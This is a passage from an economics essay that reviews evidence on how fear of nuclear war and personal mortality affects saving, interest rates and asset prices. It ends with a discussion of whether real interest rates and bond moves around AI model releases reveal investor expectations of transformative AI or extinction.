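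Later history does not support the theory either. In 1991 the editors moved the Clock's hands back to seventeen minutes to midnight, further than ever before, but American households saved a shrinking share of their income over the following decade. The stock market boom may explain the decline, since people who feel richer tend to spend more. But a link between the Clock and saving is hard to rely on if it disappears when share prices rise.

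### Twenty countries in the early 1980s

Polls measure public fear more directly than the Clock does. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, used surveys in which Gallup's international partners asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, the chance of a world war within ten years. He compared the share who answered 5 or more with net private saving in twenty rich countries, averaged over 1981 to 1984. The table shows nine of these countries.

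| Country | Saw at least an even chance of world war (%) | Net private saving rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.5 | 9.6 |
| Spain | 48.7 | 10.4 |
| Canada | 43.0 | 16.3 |
| France | 42.2 | 9.8 |
| Japan | 38.0 | 19.3 |
| Britain | 31.7 | 11.4 |
| Sweden | 30.3 | 9.5 |
| Italy | 28.4 | 19.5 |
| Greece | 18.2 | 18.9 |

When Slemrod gave more weight to larger countries, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people who feared war was associated with a saving rate 2.5 percentage points lower. The estimated drop grew to 4.1 points after he controlled for income growth, the shares of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions, and how many older men still worked. Leaving out the United States raised it slightly, to 4.3 points.

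The result depends heavily on the weights. When every country counts equally, the estimate drops to 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.0, so it could easily be zero. Chow and colleagues think that three outliers produce the whole relationship, and a simple comparison without controls supports them. When the United States, Spain and Greece are left out and the other countries count equally, saving is slightly higher where more people feared war. Japan was the sixth most fearful of the twenty countries in the years Slemrod studied, although he points to its high saving and its low fear in a 1986 poll.

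An effect of 4.1 points also looks too large for the theory. In Slemrod's two-period example, with a relative risk aversion of 2, someone who had seen no danger and now expects an even chance of dying in a war before the second period would save about 10 points less of their income. If one person in ten changed their mind in this way, national saving would fall by about 1 point. An even chance in every decade means a seven-in-eight chance over thirty years, and if those people believed that, saving would fall by about 2.5 points. To reach 4.1, many people whose estimate of the risk didn't cross 50 per cent would also have to become more frightened. The fearful countries probably saved less partly for other reasons.

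### What frightened savers told interviewers

Comparing people within one country removes differences in pensions, taxes and national habits. For this purpose, Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett had Americans surveyed by telephone in April and October 1990. The interviewers asked whether people had put more into their savings during 1989 than they had taken out, and whether they thought a nuclear war within ten years was very likely, somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely or very unlikely.

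*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that people who thought war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down. More fearful people also had less favourable changes in saving, and their planned saving was lower relative to their current saving. These links remained after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

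This is the best of the Cold War evidence because it links each person's fear to their own saving. But it can't show that the fear came first. Someone who has just lost a job may run down their savings and also take a darker view of the world, and controls for psychological traits only partly deal with that. Between the two rounds, Iraq invaded Kuwait and the American economy entered a recession, which gave people new reasons to worry about both war and money. The question about 1989 recorded whether savings had gone up or down, but not by how much, so the answers are of little use for estimating how far national saving would fall in a crisis.

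Other studies give less support for a link between fear of war and saving. Slemrod reports that Russett and Miles Lackey had earlier found no consistent link with total saving across several rich countries, though they did find one among individual American savers. In 1994 Russett and three colleagues compared American saving with decades of polls, combining different questions and interpolating to fill some gaps. Chow and colleagues thought the result looked "a bit like noise".

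### Fear and Treasury bill rates

If fear did reduce saving, the effect should also show up in interest rates. Hendershott and Peek (1989), in *Treasury Bill Rates in the 1970s and 1980s*, looked for it in six-month Treasury bill yields from 1959 to 1988. They wanted to explain why real interest rates jumped in the early 1980s. A standard model fitted to the years before 1980 underpredicted the after-tax real rate by as much as 5.5 percentage points in early 1982, even though it included expected inflation, the state of the economy, the budget deficit, the money supply and the surpluses of oil-exporting countries.

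The Doomsday Clock's estimated effect at first had the predicted sign but was only 1.4 times its standard error. It became statistically significant, at 2.1 times its standard error, once the model included a better measure of monetary policy. Between 1979–80 and 1981–84, the after-tax real rate rose by 4.4 percentage points. By the paper's estimates, greater fear of nuclear war caused about 0.4 points of that rise, changes in expected inflation about 2 points, and the disappearance of the oil exporters' surpluses about 1.6.

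An effect of 0.4 points is believable. In the simple formula for interest rates, it would mean that people had raised their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points. But the Clock was unusually close to midnight in exactly the years when rates were unusually high, so the effect could be due to something else about the early 1980s that the model leaves out. Hendershott and Peek suggest that Ronald Reagan's election and his "evil empire" speeches made people more afraid. The Clock had already moved to four minutes to midnight in January 1981, though, the month he took office, and he gave the best-known of those speeches in March 1983, well after rates had jumped.

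### When the danger is personal

Researchers can establish cause more firmly when some people learn that they will live longer or die sooner than others. In Malawi, where about 15 per cent of adults had HIV at the peak of the epidemic, the government began offering free antiretroviral drugs in 2004. *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, by Baranov and Kohler, follows villagers from 2006 to 2010, a period in which nearby clinics started to supply the drugs. It compares changes in savings between people who lived close to a clinic and people who lived further away.

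By 2010, living about 6 kilometres closer to HIV treatment had raised the chance that a person had any savings by 10 percentage points, where only one in five people had savings at the start. It had also added about 6 years to how long people expected to live. Baranov and Kohler calculate that each extra year of life expectancy raised the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points. The effect was similar among people without HIV, so better health from the drugs can't be the main reason. Reported earnings did not change.

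The survey did not ask about savings before 2006, so the study could not directly check whether savings near the clinics were already following a different trend. It estimated earlier savings from other information and found no sign of a different trend. The direction of the effect is informative because theory allows either one. People who expect a longer old age need more savings, but people who expect more years of work may need less. Chow and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers told randomly chosen Malawians aged 45 or over that they were too pessimistic about their survival. Those people then invested more in crops and livestock.

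Huntington's disease provides a test of whether people who expect to die earlier invest less in their future. It is an inherited, fatal brain disease whose symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and the child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who had the same initial risk but differed in whether they had inherited the mutation. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. A 10 per cent shorter life expectancy was associated with roughly 10 per cent lower college attendance.

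*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011), by the same researchers, found that people respond very differently to a danger that is still uncertain. It studied 1,001 North Americans at risk of Huntington's disease who had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. Those who became certain that they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as those certain that they did not, and much more likely to report a major financial change. These figures are rough because few people were certain, and the questionnaire didn't show whether the financial change meant saving less.

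People who remained uncertain mostly made retirement and financial decisions similar to those of people without the mutation, even when doctors saw signs that made the disease at least 90 per cent likely. Among those with unmistakable signs, the average person put their own chance of carrying the mutation at 52 per cent, and 11 per cent said they had no chance. Fewer than one in ten took the test during the study, although it cost only a few hundred dollars.

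Oster and colleagues explain this by the comfort of hopeful beliefs. An untested person can enjoy expecting a long life, but makes some bad decisions later as a result. Someone with even odds of dying early has a lot to gain from planning for it, so small stakes can't explain the lack of planning. The finding matters for nuclear war because no test can settle whether one is coming. Americans in 1962 were in the same position as the untested patients, many of whom did nothing about a risk far higher than the one the polls suggest people feared from Cuba.

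### Births after the Cuban crisis

Having a child, like saving, depends on what people expect of the future. Raschky and Wang (2012), in *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World*, found that births rose after the missile crisis in states closer to Cuba and in states with more military installations. They suggested that people who thought they might soon die would stop caring about the future and "indulge in reproductive activities".

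The journal version, *Reproductive behaviour at the end of the world*, instead emphasises the fall in births in states further from Cuba. It adds that people may avoid having children when they expect to live through the aftermath of a catastrophe. Both versions report that births differed between states near Cuba and those further away. According to an extract in The Dupuy Institute's *We Will Bury You, Part Dva* (2018), the crisis had no effect on births nationwide.

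This is weak evidence about saving. A couple who expected the world to end might have more sex but would have less reason to plan a family, so either a rise or a fall in births could fit the theory. The result for military installations is more interesting than the one for distance from Cuba, because families may have noticed a danger that did not show up in Finer's small sample of companies from states with major military sites.

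### From one person's death to everyone's

The Malawian figure of 0.2 points of income saved per year of expected life can be used to estimate roughly how a danger to everyone might affect saving. A lasting 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction would take about 7 years off the expected life of someone who otherwise had 40 left. That person would save about 1.4 points less of their income, which is close to Slemrod's estimate from the Clock. A single crisis with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would take off only 0.4 years and reduce saving by less than 0.1 points, too little for any survey or national statistic from October 1962 to have detected.

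The prospect of extinction might reduce saving more than these numbers imply. A villager who expects to die young can still save for her children, but she loses that reason if she expects them to die too. Fear of a war that people might survive could instead lead them to save more as a precaution, whereas a patient with a fatal disease has little reason to save for a life after it.

Saving also affects interest rates differently when everyone is in danger. One person who stops saving has no effect on the interest rate, which rises only if many people want to save less at once. Chow and colleagues accept that studies of personal mortality support only the part of this argument about saving.

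Slemrod points out that a nuclear war would destroy factories as well as people, so companies that fear one should also invest and borrow less. If companies cut their borrowing by as much as households cut their saving, the interest rate would not change. Hendershott and Peek expect the fall in saving to be larger, because households save for a retirement decades away while companies need new equipment to stay in business now. This argument is convincing for lorries and machine tools, but less so for power stations and housing, which can take decades to pay for themselves.

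## Nuclear threats since 1998, with modern market data

Inflation-linked Treasury bonds let researchers follow real interest rates daily in recent crises, which they could not do for 1962. The gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds shows roughly how much inflation investors expect. The Federal Reserve's *TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation* gives daily estimates from 1999, but warns that risk premiums may also affect the gap. In a panic, for example, investors may pay extra for ordinary Treasury bonds because these are easier to sell.

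### Options, swaps and who would pay

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price. If the S&P index stands at 900, the right to sell it at 600 is worth exercising only after a fall of more than a third. The option's price therefore shows how much investors will pay for protection against a crash.

The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if a bond's issuer defaults. If the fee is 0.9 per cent of the insured sum and a default would destroy 60 per cent of the bond's value, the risk-neutral chance of default is about 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 per cent a year. For a South Korean government bond, that figure covers default from any cause, including war.

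Both contracts depend on institutions that a nuclear war might destroy. An option pays only if the clearing house that guarantees it still has solvent members. A swap also requires a committee to declare a default and an auction to determine the loss. A New York bank could probably honour a dollar swap on South Korea after a war confined to the Korean peninsula, but perhaps not after a war between the United States and Russia. Suppose a contract promises $100 after a nuclear war, the risk-neutral chance of war is 2 per cent, and buyers think they have a one-in-four chance of being paid if war happens. They will offer 50 cents, the same as they would if payment were certain and the chance of war were 0.5 per cent.

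### The odds of war in Iraq

A researcher who knows how much the chance of war changed each day can compare those changes with stock prices. The best example is from a conventional war, the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. From September 2002, the Irish betting exchange Tradesports offered a contract that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date. A price of $7.50 implied a 75 per cent chance that he would be out of power by then.

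In *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003) treated this as the chance of war, since experts thought Saddam was unlikely to lose power peacefully. The contract's price had a correlation of 0.88 with the odds of invasion published in *Slate* by the journalist William Saletan, who did not know the betting market existed.

They then compared changes over five trading days:

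percentage change in the S&P index = constant + b × change in the chance of war + noise

Their estimate of b was −0.145, with a standard error of 0.057. When the chance of war rose by 10 percentage points, stocks thus tended to fall by about 1.5 per cent, while oil tended to rise by about $1 a barrel. Daily changes gave a smaller estimated fall in stocks, between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent, probably because the betting price was slow to reflect news. When they used Saletan's odds to correct for errors in the betting price, the estimated fall rose to 4.4 per cent.

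Bond yields fell as the chance of war rose. Moving from no chance of war to certainty would have lowered five-year yields by about 1 percentage point, ten-year yields by two-thirds of a point and thirty-year yields by two-fifths of a point. Almost all of this was a fall in real yields, as theory predicts when people expect a disaster they will survive. A brief danger should affect thirty-year yields only a sixth as much as five-year yields, but the estimated effect was about two-fifths as large. This suggests that investors expected lasting damage or wanted safe bonds of any maturity.

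Leigh and colleagues also used options to estimate the range of outcomes that investors feared. Someone who buys the right to purchase the index at 590, sells two such rights at 600 and buys another at 610 gets paid only if the index ends between 590 and 610. The price of this package shows how much investors value a payout in that range. The researchers repeated the calculation across many index levels and compared days with high and low odds of war. Assuming a relative risk aversion of 1, they estimated a 70 per cent chance that war would lower stocks by up to 15 per cent, a 20 per cent chance of a fall of 15 to 30 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of a larger fall. An event study that measures only the average effect would miss this small chance of a very large fall.

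The study has clear limits. Trading in the June 2003 contract had totalled only $78,351 by early February. Its price stayed between 37 and 80 per cent, so the prediction that stocks would fall 15 per cent if war were certain is an extrapolation. News that made war more likely may also have changed what investors expected of President Bush's broader foreign policy.

Later evidence makes the result more believable. *Using Markets to Inform Policy* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) reports that the relationships held after the original sample, and that the industries most sensitive to war news recovered when the war initially went better than expected. *The Effects of War Risk on US Financial Markets* (Rigobon and Sack) compares days with a lot of war news to other days in the ten weeks before the invasion, without using betting odds. It also finds that war risk lowered stocks and Treasury yields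 and raised oil prices.

The method is much harder to apply to nuclear war because the probability of war usually changes so little. If a nuclear war would halve stock prices and a threat raises its probability by 0.5 percentage points, stocks should fall by 0.25 per cent. But they commonly move by about 1 per cent in a day for other reasons, so a researcher would need about 64 such threats to distinguish the average effect from zero.

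Betting prices are also unreliable for very unlikely events. If a contract that pays $100 after a nuclear attack is worth $1 but trades at $2, someone who sells it has to set aside $98 to earn an average profit of $1. If the contract lasts a year, the same $98 may earn more in Treasury bills, so the price can stay at $2.

### North Korea's tests and the Seoul stock market

Kim and Roland (2011), in *Are the Markets Afraid of Kim Jong-Il?*, found almost no reaction in South Korean markets to 20 events involving North Korea between 2000 and 2008, including missile launches, a naval battle and summit meetings. They examined the KOSPI share index, the exchange rate of the won, and the gap between Korean and American government bond yields, after allowing for movements in foreign markets. South Korea should be a good place to look for the effect of nuclear fear on prices, because Seoul is close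 to the border and North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

When the five days around each event were tested together, only three of the 60 results were statistically significant. That is about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5 per cent threshold, although two of the three passed a stricter test. Those two were for share prices around the first summit between the Korean leaders, which may have raised hopes of doing business with the North. The third was the fall in the won around the North's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006.

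South Korean shares had an abnormal return of −5.4 per cent over the three trading days that ended with that test (t = 2.11), and the won lost 1.9 per cent. The gap in bond yields hardly changed. Kim and Roland conclude that investors did not find the North's threats credible, because an attack would have brought down the North's own government.

Their evidence is too imprecise for such a firm conclusion. The standard error of the three-day return was about 2.5 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a fall as large as the 2.63 per cent that followed Kennedy's speech. A nuclear test also mainly shows what a government can do, and may reveal little about what it intends. If investors already put the yearly chance of war at 2 per cent and a missile launch did not change that estimate, share prices would not react even though the danger was serious.

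Later tests seemed to have less effect. Ferrier, in *Provoking the Market*, reports that the KOSPI took five trading days to recover from each of the tests in 2006 and 2009, but less than a day in 2013. It slipped 0.26 per cent on the day of the January 2016 test, which most people blamed on a devaluation of the Chinese currency. Intraday swings in share prices were more than three times their usual size on the days of the first two tests, but not on the days of the next two.

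*Does Nuclear Uncertainty Threaten Financial Markets?* (Huh and Pyun, 2018) used weekly Google searches to measure public attention to North Korea's nuclear tests. Greater attention was associated with lower South Korean share prices only for the first test, though bank shares did badly throughout the period.

The response did not fade steadily everywhere, however. Kollias, Papadamou and Psarianos (2014), in *Rogue State Behavior and Markets*, compared nine stock exchanges in the region and found that the second test did the most harm. North Korea had announced the first test in advance, and the third came during an existing military crisis, so the second may have been the biggest surprise. In Seoul, the KOSPI dipped only slightly on the day of the second test but fell another 2.06 per cent the next day, so a study of the test day alone would miss most of the decline.

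The weaker response to later tests may mean that investors had learned that a test was not followed by an attack, or that they had stopped paying attention, and prices would look the same in either case.

Comparisons between companies and countries give mixed evidence about what investors feared. Jung, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Geopolitical Risk on Stock Returns*, found that tension with North Korea lowered returns most for South Korean companies that were large, had more domestic shareholders or had more fixed assets. The last result would fit a fear of war, because companies can't easily move factories away from Seoul. But *The Impact of North Korea’s Nuclear Tests on Asian Stock Markets* (2021) found that Chinese shares were the most sensitive to the tests, while Japanese shares barely reacted. Fear of North Korean missiles can't easily explain that, since Japan is a much more likely target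 than China.

American threats may have worried investors more than North Korean tests did. Fortune (2017) reports that options to sell the won for dollars cost more after Donald Trump's election in November 2016 than during the fifth nuclear test two months earlier. These prices are weak evidence of nuclear fear, because Trump had also promised to change American trade policy, which mattered greatly to South Korea as an exporter. In August 2017, after he threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", the KOSPI lost about 3 per cent in three days. This fall is a clearer sign of concern about war, though it was small for a market so close to the border.

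Insurance prices are also hard to interpret because some buyers may not be betting on war. In April 2013, when North Korea threatened a nuclear strike, investors bought options and credit default swaps on South Korea. According to VCPost's *North Korea’s threats alarms investors* (2013), the buyers included banks that had sold large amounts of a popular investment linked to Korean debt. Their purchases could raise the price of a swap even if the banks had no particular view about the chance of war.

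### Russia's nuclear threats in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and three days later President Vladimir Putin put Russian nuclear forces on alert. The table shows how American markets moved after that order and after two later alarms.

| Trading day | Nuclear news | Other major news | S&P index | Gold | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Putin's alert the day before | Sanctions; oil up 4.6% | −0.3% | +1.3% | Down 13 basis points |
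| 21 September | Putin says his threat to use every available weapon is no bluff | Federal Reserve raises rates by 0.75 points | −1.7% | Up slightly | Down slightly |
| 7 October | President Biden had warned of "Armageddon" the evening before | Strong American jobs report | −2.8% | Down | Up |

The figures for 28 February come from BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stocks close well off day’s lows while bonds climb* (2022). The S&P index was down 1.6 per cent earlier in the day but recovered most of the loss. Expected inflation rose along with oil prices, so real yields fell at least as much as nominal yields.

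The rise in gold and the fall in yields fit a rush to safety, but most of the pattern can be explained without nuclear weapons. European shares were down 2 to 3 per cent that morning. FXStreet's *Wake Up Wall Street (SPY) (QQQ)* (2022) compared the situation to the Cuban crisis, but linked the fall in yields to a growing threat of recession, especially in Europe. Russian companies listed in London fell much further because sanctions threatened to cut them off from foreign investors. The bank Sberbank lost 74 per cent and the gas company Gazprom lost 53 per cent. American shares ended the day almost unchanged, but they should have fallen if investors had mainly feared a war that would destroy the United States as well as Europe.

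The timing of the September threat makes its effect on markets easier to isolate. Putin spoke in the morning, and European shares closed higher that day, hours before the Federal Reserve announced its decision. The later fall in American shares is therefore weak evidence of how investors judged the threat.

On 7 October, yields rose and gold fell, as would be expected after a jobs report that made further interest rate rises more likely. Fear of extinction could in theory have the same effects, because it should lower the price of every asset. But yields had already been rising for weeks as the Federal Reserve tightened policy to fight inflation, and the real yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose by nearly a percentage point in September alone. In the simplest model, a lasting 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction would raise real yields by about as much, so a researcher who ignored the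 central bank could mistake the effect of its policy for fear of nuclear war.

In March 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in prediction tournaments, put the chance of a deadly nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO in the following month at 0.067 per cent. Even if such a war made all shares worthless, that risk would lower their price by less than 0.1 per cent.

In early October 2022, the group estimated a 5.3 per cent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, and a 2.5 per cent chance that such an attack would spread beyond Ukraine. Together these give about a 0.13 per cent chance of a wider nuclear war. If a strike confined to Ukraine would lower American shares by 15 per cent and a wider war by 60 per cent, the two risks together should have lowered share prices by about 0.9 per cent. Shares ordinarily moved about that much in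 a day in 2022, so the market's behaviour was compatible with these forecasts but does little to confirm them.

The physicist Max Tegmark thought the danger was much greater, and that October he put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at one in six. If investors had come to agree, and expected a war to halve the value of shares, prices should have fallen by about 8 per cent. Instead, the S&P index gained about 8 per cent over the month. This is decent evidence that most investors did not share his view and act on it, but it does little to show whether he was right. According to later press reports, American intelligence had warned that the chance of Russian nuclear use could reach 50 per cent if Russia's forces in southern Ukraine collapsed, but the warning was secret, so investors could not have known of it.

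### India, Pakistan and Iran

India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Shares in Karachi fell about 3 per cent that day and 6 per cent the next. Indian shares hardly moved on either day but fell about 1 per cent on 9 May. American shares rose on both 7 and 8 May. A nuclear war would have devastated India as well as Pakistan, so Karachi's larger fall suggests that investors were mostly worried about what a conventional war would do to Pakistan's weaker economy.

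The most explicit nuclear signal came on Saturday 10 May, when Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned, and India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire the same day. The main stock exchanges were closed, as they had been on the most dangerous Saturday of the Cuban crisis. When they reopened on Monday, shares rose more than 9 per cent in Karachi and almost 4 per cent in Mumbai. Relief about the war was only part of the reason, because the International Monetary Fund had just approved a payment of about $1 billion to Pakistan, and the United States and China had agreed to cut tariffs, which also lifted American shares by about 3 per cent.

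Wars with Iran have moved markets mainly through oil. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, S&P index futures initially fell by 1.6 per cent but soon recovered, according to The Economist. The magazine attributes this to America now being an energy exporter, which makes expensive oil less damaging to the country's economy than it was in 1973 or 1990.

*Geopolitics vs. Markets*, a post on the investment blog A Wealth of Common Sense, described a day during the 2026 war when stocks, bonds and gold fell while oil rose. Its list of investors' worries covers inflation, borrowing costs, energy prices and the length of the war, but not nuclear weapons. Iran was not known to have any. The rise in oil prices is also evidence that investors did not fear annihilation, as was the jump in commodity futures in 1962.

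### Should investors ignore nuclear war?

Many professional investors say that the danger of nuclear war should not change which investments people hold. Peter Berezin, chief strategist at BCA Research, made this argument unusually explicitly in March 2022. He put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10 per cent, but advised clients to remain optimistic about stocks because their portfolios would no longer matter if a missile were on its way.

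He is nearly right in the case of a war that kills everyone. No asset would pay off afterwards, so the only useful response is to spend more now, and a household gains little from that unless such a war is likely.

Berezin's advice also shows why calm prices are hard to interpret. His estimate for the year was more than ten times the annual figure implied by Samotsvety's monthly one, but he still recommended stocks. If other investors reasoned as he did, share prices could stay high whether they put the chance of annihilation at 10 per cent or close to zero.

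The argument is much weaker for a limited nuclear war. A single weapon used in Ukraine, or even an exchange between India and Pakistan, would leave most of the world's investors alive and in need of money. An investor in London who feared such a war could protect herself with cash or a put option. Someone in Seoul has fewer good choices. *The Economist* notes that South Koreans can hardly protect themselves against a nuclear attack and that many prefer to ignore the possibility. But they can invest some savings abroad, which would help those who survived.

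Advisers also point out that stocks usually recover from wars. On 28 February 2022, Solita Marcelli of the bank UBS told clients that it was not the time to reduce risk. She said that American stocks had risen within three months of 14 out of 18 major military conflicts since 1945, with a median gain of about 2 per cent. Stocks gain about that much in an average three months, so the record suggests that investors shouldn't sell whenever a conventional war breaks out. The record provides almost no evidence about nuclear war, because none of the 18 conflicts became one.

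*A Wealth of Common Sense* makes a similar argument about the two world wars, during which the Dow gained a combined 115 per cent. But the Dow tracks American companies, and no enemy occupied the United States, which emerged from both wars richer than its rivals. Investors who held Polish shares in 1939 lost almost everything.

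## What the record implies for reading AI risk from markets

Lars Christensen inferred from calm stock prices that the Cuban crisis was less dangerous than historians believe. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues drew a similar inference about AI from low interest rates, arguing that long-term rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI within the next 30 years. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Their argument holds only if investors notice a danger, judge its size and act on it in the bond market, and the nuclear record offers some evidence on each of these.

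### The argument from low interest rates

In their November 2023 academic paper, Chow and colleagues consider two outcomes. "Aligned" AI, which pursues goals that match human values, makes the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year. "Unaligned" AI causes human extinction. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon, and none if they expect to be dead, so either belief should make savings scarce and push up real interest rates.

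Chow and colleagues calculate that the real rate would rise from 3 to 31 per cent if investors were certain that growth was about to rise from 2 to 30 per cent a year. No real rate in their data had gone above 5 per cent. In the United States the 30-year real rate was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, and it had been below zero that March. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4 per cent. At that yield, a buyer who holds the bond for 50 years gets back about 30 per cent of the buying power they put in. Investors who expected AI to either make them rich or kill them by 2040 would have had little reason to buy it.

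Investors can't be certain about AI, so Chow and colleagues also built a model that assigns probabilities to different outcomes. They used forecasts from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, smoothed into a yearly chance of transformative AI of 2 per cent until 2030, 3 per cent until 2036 and 4 per cent until 2052. In the model, if transformative AI arrives, there is a 15 per cent chance that everyone dies and an 85 per cent chance that growth jumps to 30 per cent a year. If it doesn't, the economy keeps growing by 1.8 per cent a year. With these forecasts, the model predicts a 30-year real rate of 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent if transformative AI is impossible. The table shows how the predicted increase depends on the forecast.

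| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The model's predicted rate of 2.8 per cent was already well above the actual rate of 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the model's simplicity and rely on the differences it predicts rather than the levels.

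Chow and colleagues conclude that investors either think transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or are badly mistaken. If investors are mistaken, anyone who knows better can profit. A rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would cut the value of US Treasury bonds by more than $1 trillion, and they doubt that professional traders would overlook a sum that large.

The link between growth and interest rates has some support in the data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds were associated with faster growth over the following decade or more. The later paper finds a similar pattern with inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and with bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth. But these data contain no boom close to the one in the argument, so the prediction for AI extrapolates very far from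 ordinary good and bad decades.

### Extinction adds little to the prediction

In the model, raising the chance that transformative AI is unaligned from zero to 100 per cent raises the predicted interest rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. The change is small because people deciding today whether to save would value a dollar received during an AI boom nearly as little as one received after extinction. The model's yearly probabilities imply about a 63 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives within 30 years. If it always killed everyone, a 30-year bond would be worth something only in the 37 per cent of cases where it had not arrived. If it never killed anyone, the bond would always pay, but after ten years of 30 per cent growth people would be almost 14 times richer and would value an extra dollar about a fourteenth as much.

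This means Chow and colleagues don't have to settle whether AI is dangerous, but also that their prediction of high rates depends mostly on the boom. Suppose an investor accepts all their figures for unaligned AI but thinks aligned AI would leave growth at 1.8 per cent. She then sees a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years, yet the 30-year rate should rise by only about a third of a percentage point.

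An effect that small is easy to miss. The 30-year real rate rose about two percentage points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Low rates at the end of 2022 were good evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth soon, but investors could have believed there was a one-in-ten chance of extinction without a noticeable effect on rates.

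After what they call a "scorched-earth literature review", Chow and colleagues report "essentially zero" existing evidence on how real rates respond to extinction risk. They think the best substitute is research on how people save when they learn that they personally will live longer or die sooner.

### Interest rates since 2022

The 30-year real interest rate was 2.75 per cent on 31 March 2026, Halperin said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. Even so, he took the rate as a sign that investors did not expect 30 per cent growth within five or ten years, and perhaps not within twenty.

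The rate has risen 1.15 percentage points since the end of 2022, about what the model predicts if investors went from ruling out transformative AI to giving it a 20 per cent chance by 2043. But the resulting rate, 2.75 per cent, is also almost exactly what the model predicts if transformative AI is impossible. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what the rate would have been without AI.

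Several ordinary causes could explain the rise in long-term interest rates since the depths of the pandemic. Halperin thinks it is probably due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. Technology companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, and he cites a Meta bond of about $27 billion. This borrowing pushes up rates even if lenders expect nothing more than a profitable new industry. Government deficits have the same effect, because governments compete with companies for savings. Halperin adds that even a rise in growth to 5 per cent a year, which he would find astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

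Anyone who took the advice to bet on higher rates has probably done well. One fund that Chow and colleagues suggested betting against holds long-term inflation-linked bonds. It loses about 20 per cent of its value when the yields on those bonds rise by one percentage point. But a trader who made this bet at the end of 2022 could have profited without being right about AI.

### Company spending and share prices

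Corporate spending suggests more optimism than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. Andrews and Farboodi describe their result as a forecast of high but very uncertain economic growth.

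The firms' investment of $760 billion is good evidence that their managers expect AI to be very profitable, but it doesn't imply explosive growth. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so 30 per cent growth would add more than $30 trillion in the first year. The investment could pay off in a far smaller boom.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make every share worthless. A boom would raise profits, but it would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, so Chow and colleagues think it could lower share prices.

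### Bond yields around AI releases

Bond movements after AI news also offer evidence of what investors think. Andrews and Farboodi followed Treasury yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. On average, yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. If the releases made transformative AI look closer, yields should have risen, according to the reasoning of Chow and colleagues.

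To test whether luck could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. After adjusting for the number of different bonds tested, they found that the probability of so large a change by chance was about 4 per cent using the 15 trading days before and after each date, and 13 per cent using 30 days on either side. A second test, which shifted the yield record backwards and forwards against the release dates, gave 8 and 15 per cent respectively. This is decent evidence that yields fell around the releases and weaker evidence that the fall lasted.

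The result is clearer when they separate the releases by how forecasts changed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people predict when the first general AI system will appear. For 17 of the releases, the median forecast moved to an earlier date and yields fell clearly. Over the shorter period, the probability of so large a change in yields by chance was below 1 per cent. For the other 13, the forecast moved to a later date, and the change in yields was small and statistically insignificant.

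This result does not depend on any single release, but dropping certain pairs or trios of releases makes it statistically insignificant. Other news can also interfere. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and frightened investors began rushing into Treasury bonds.

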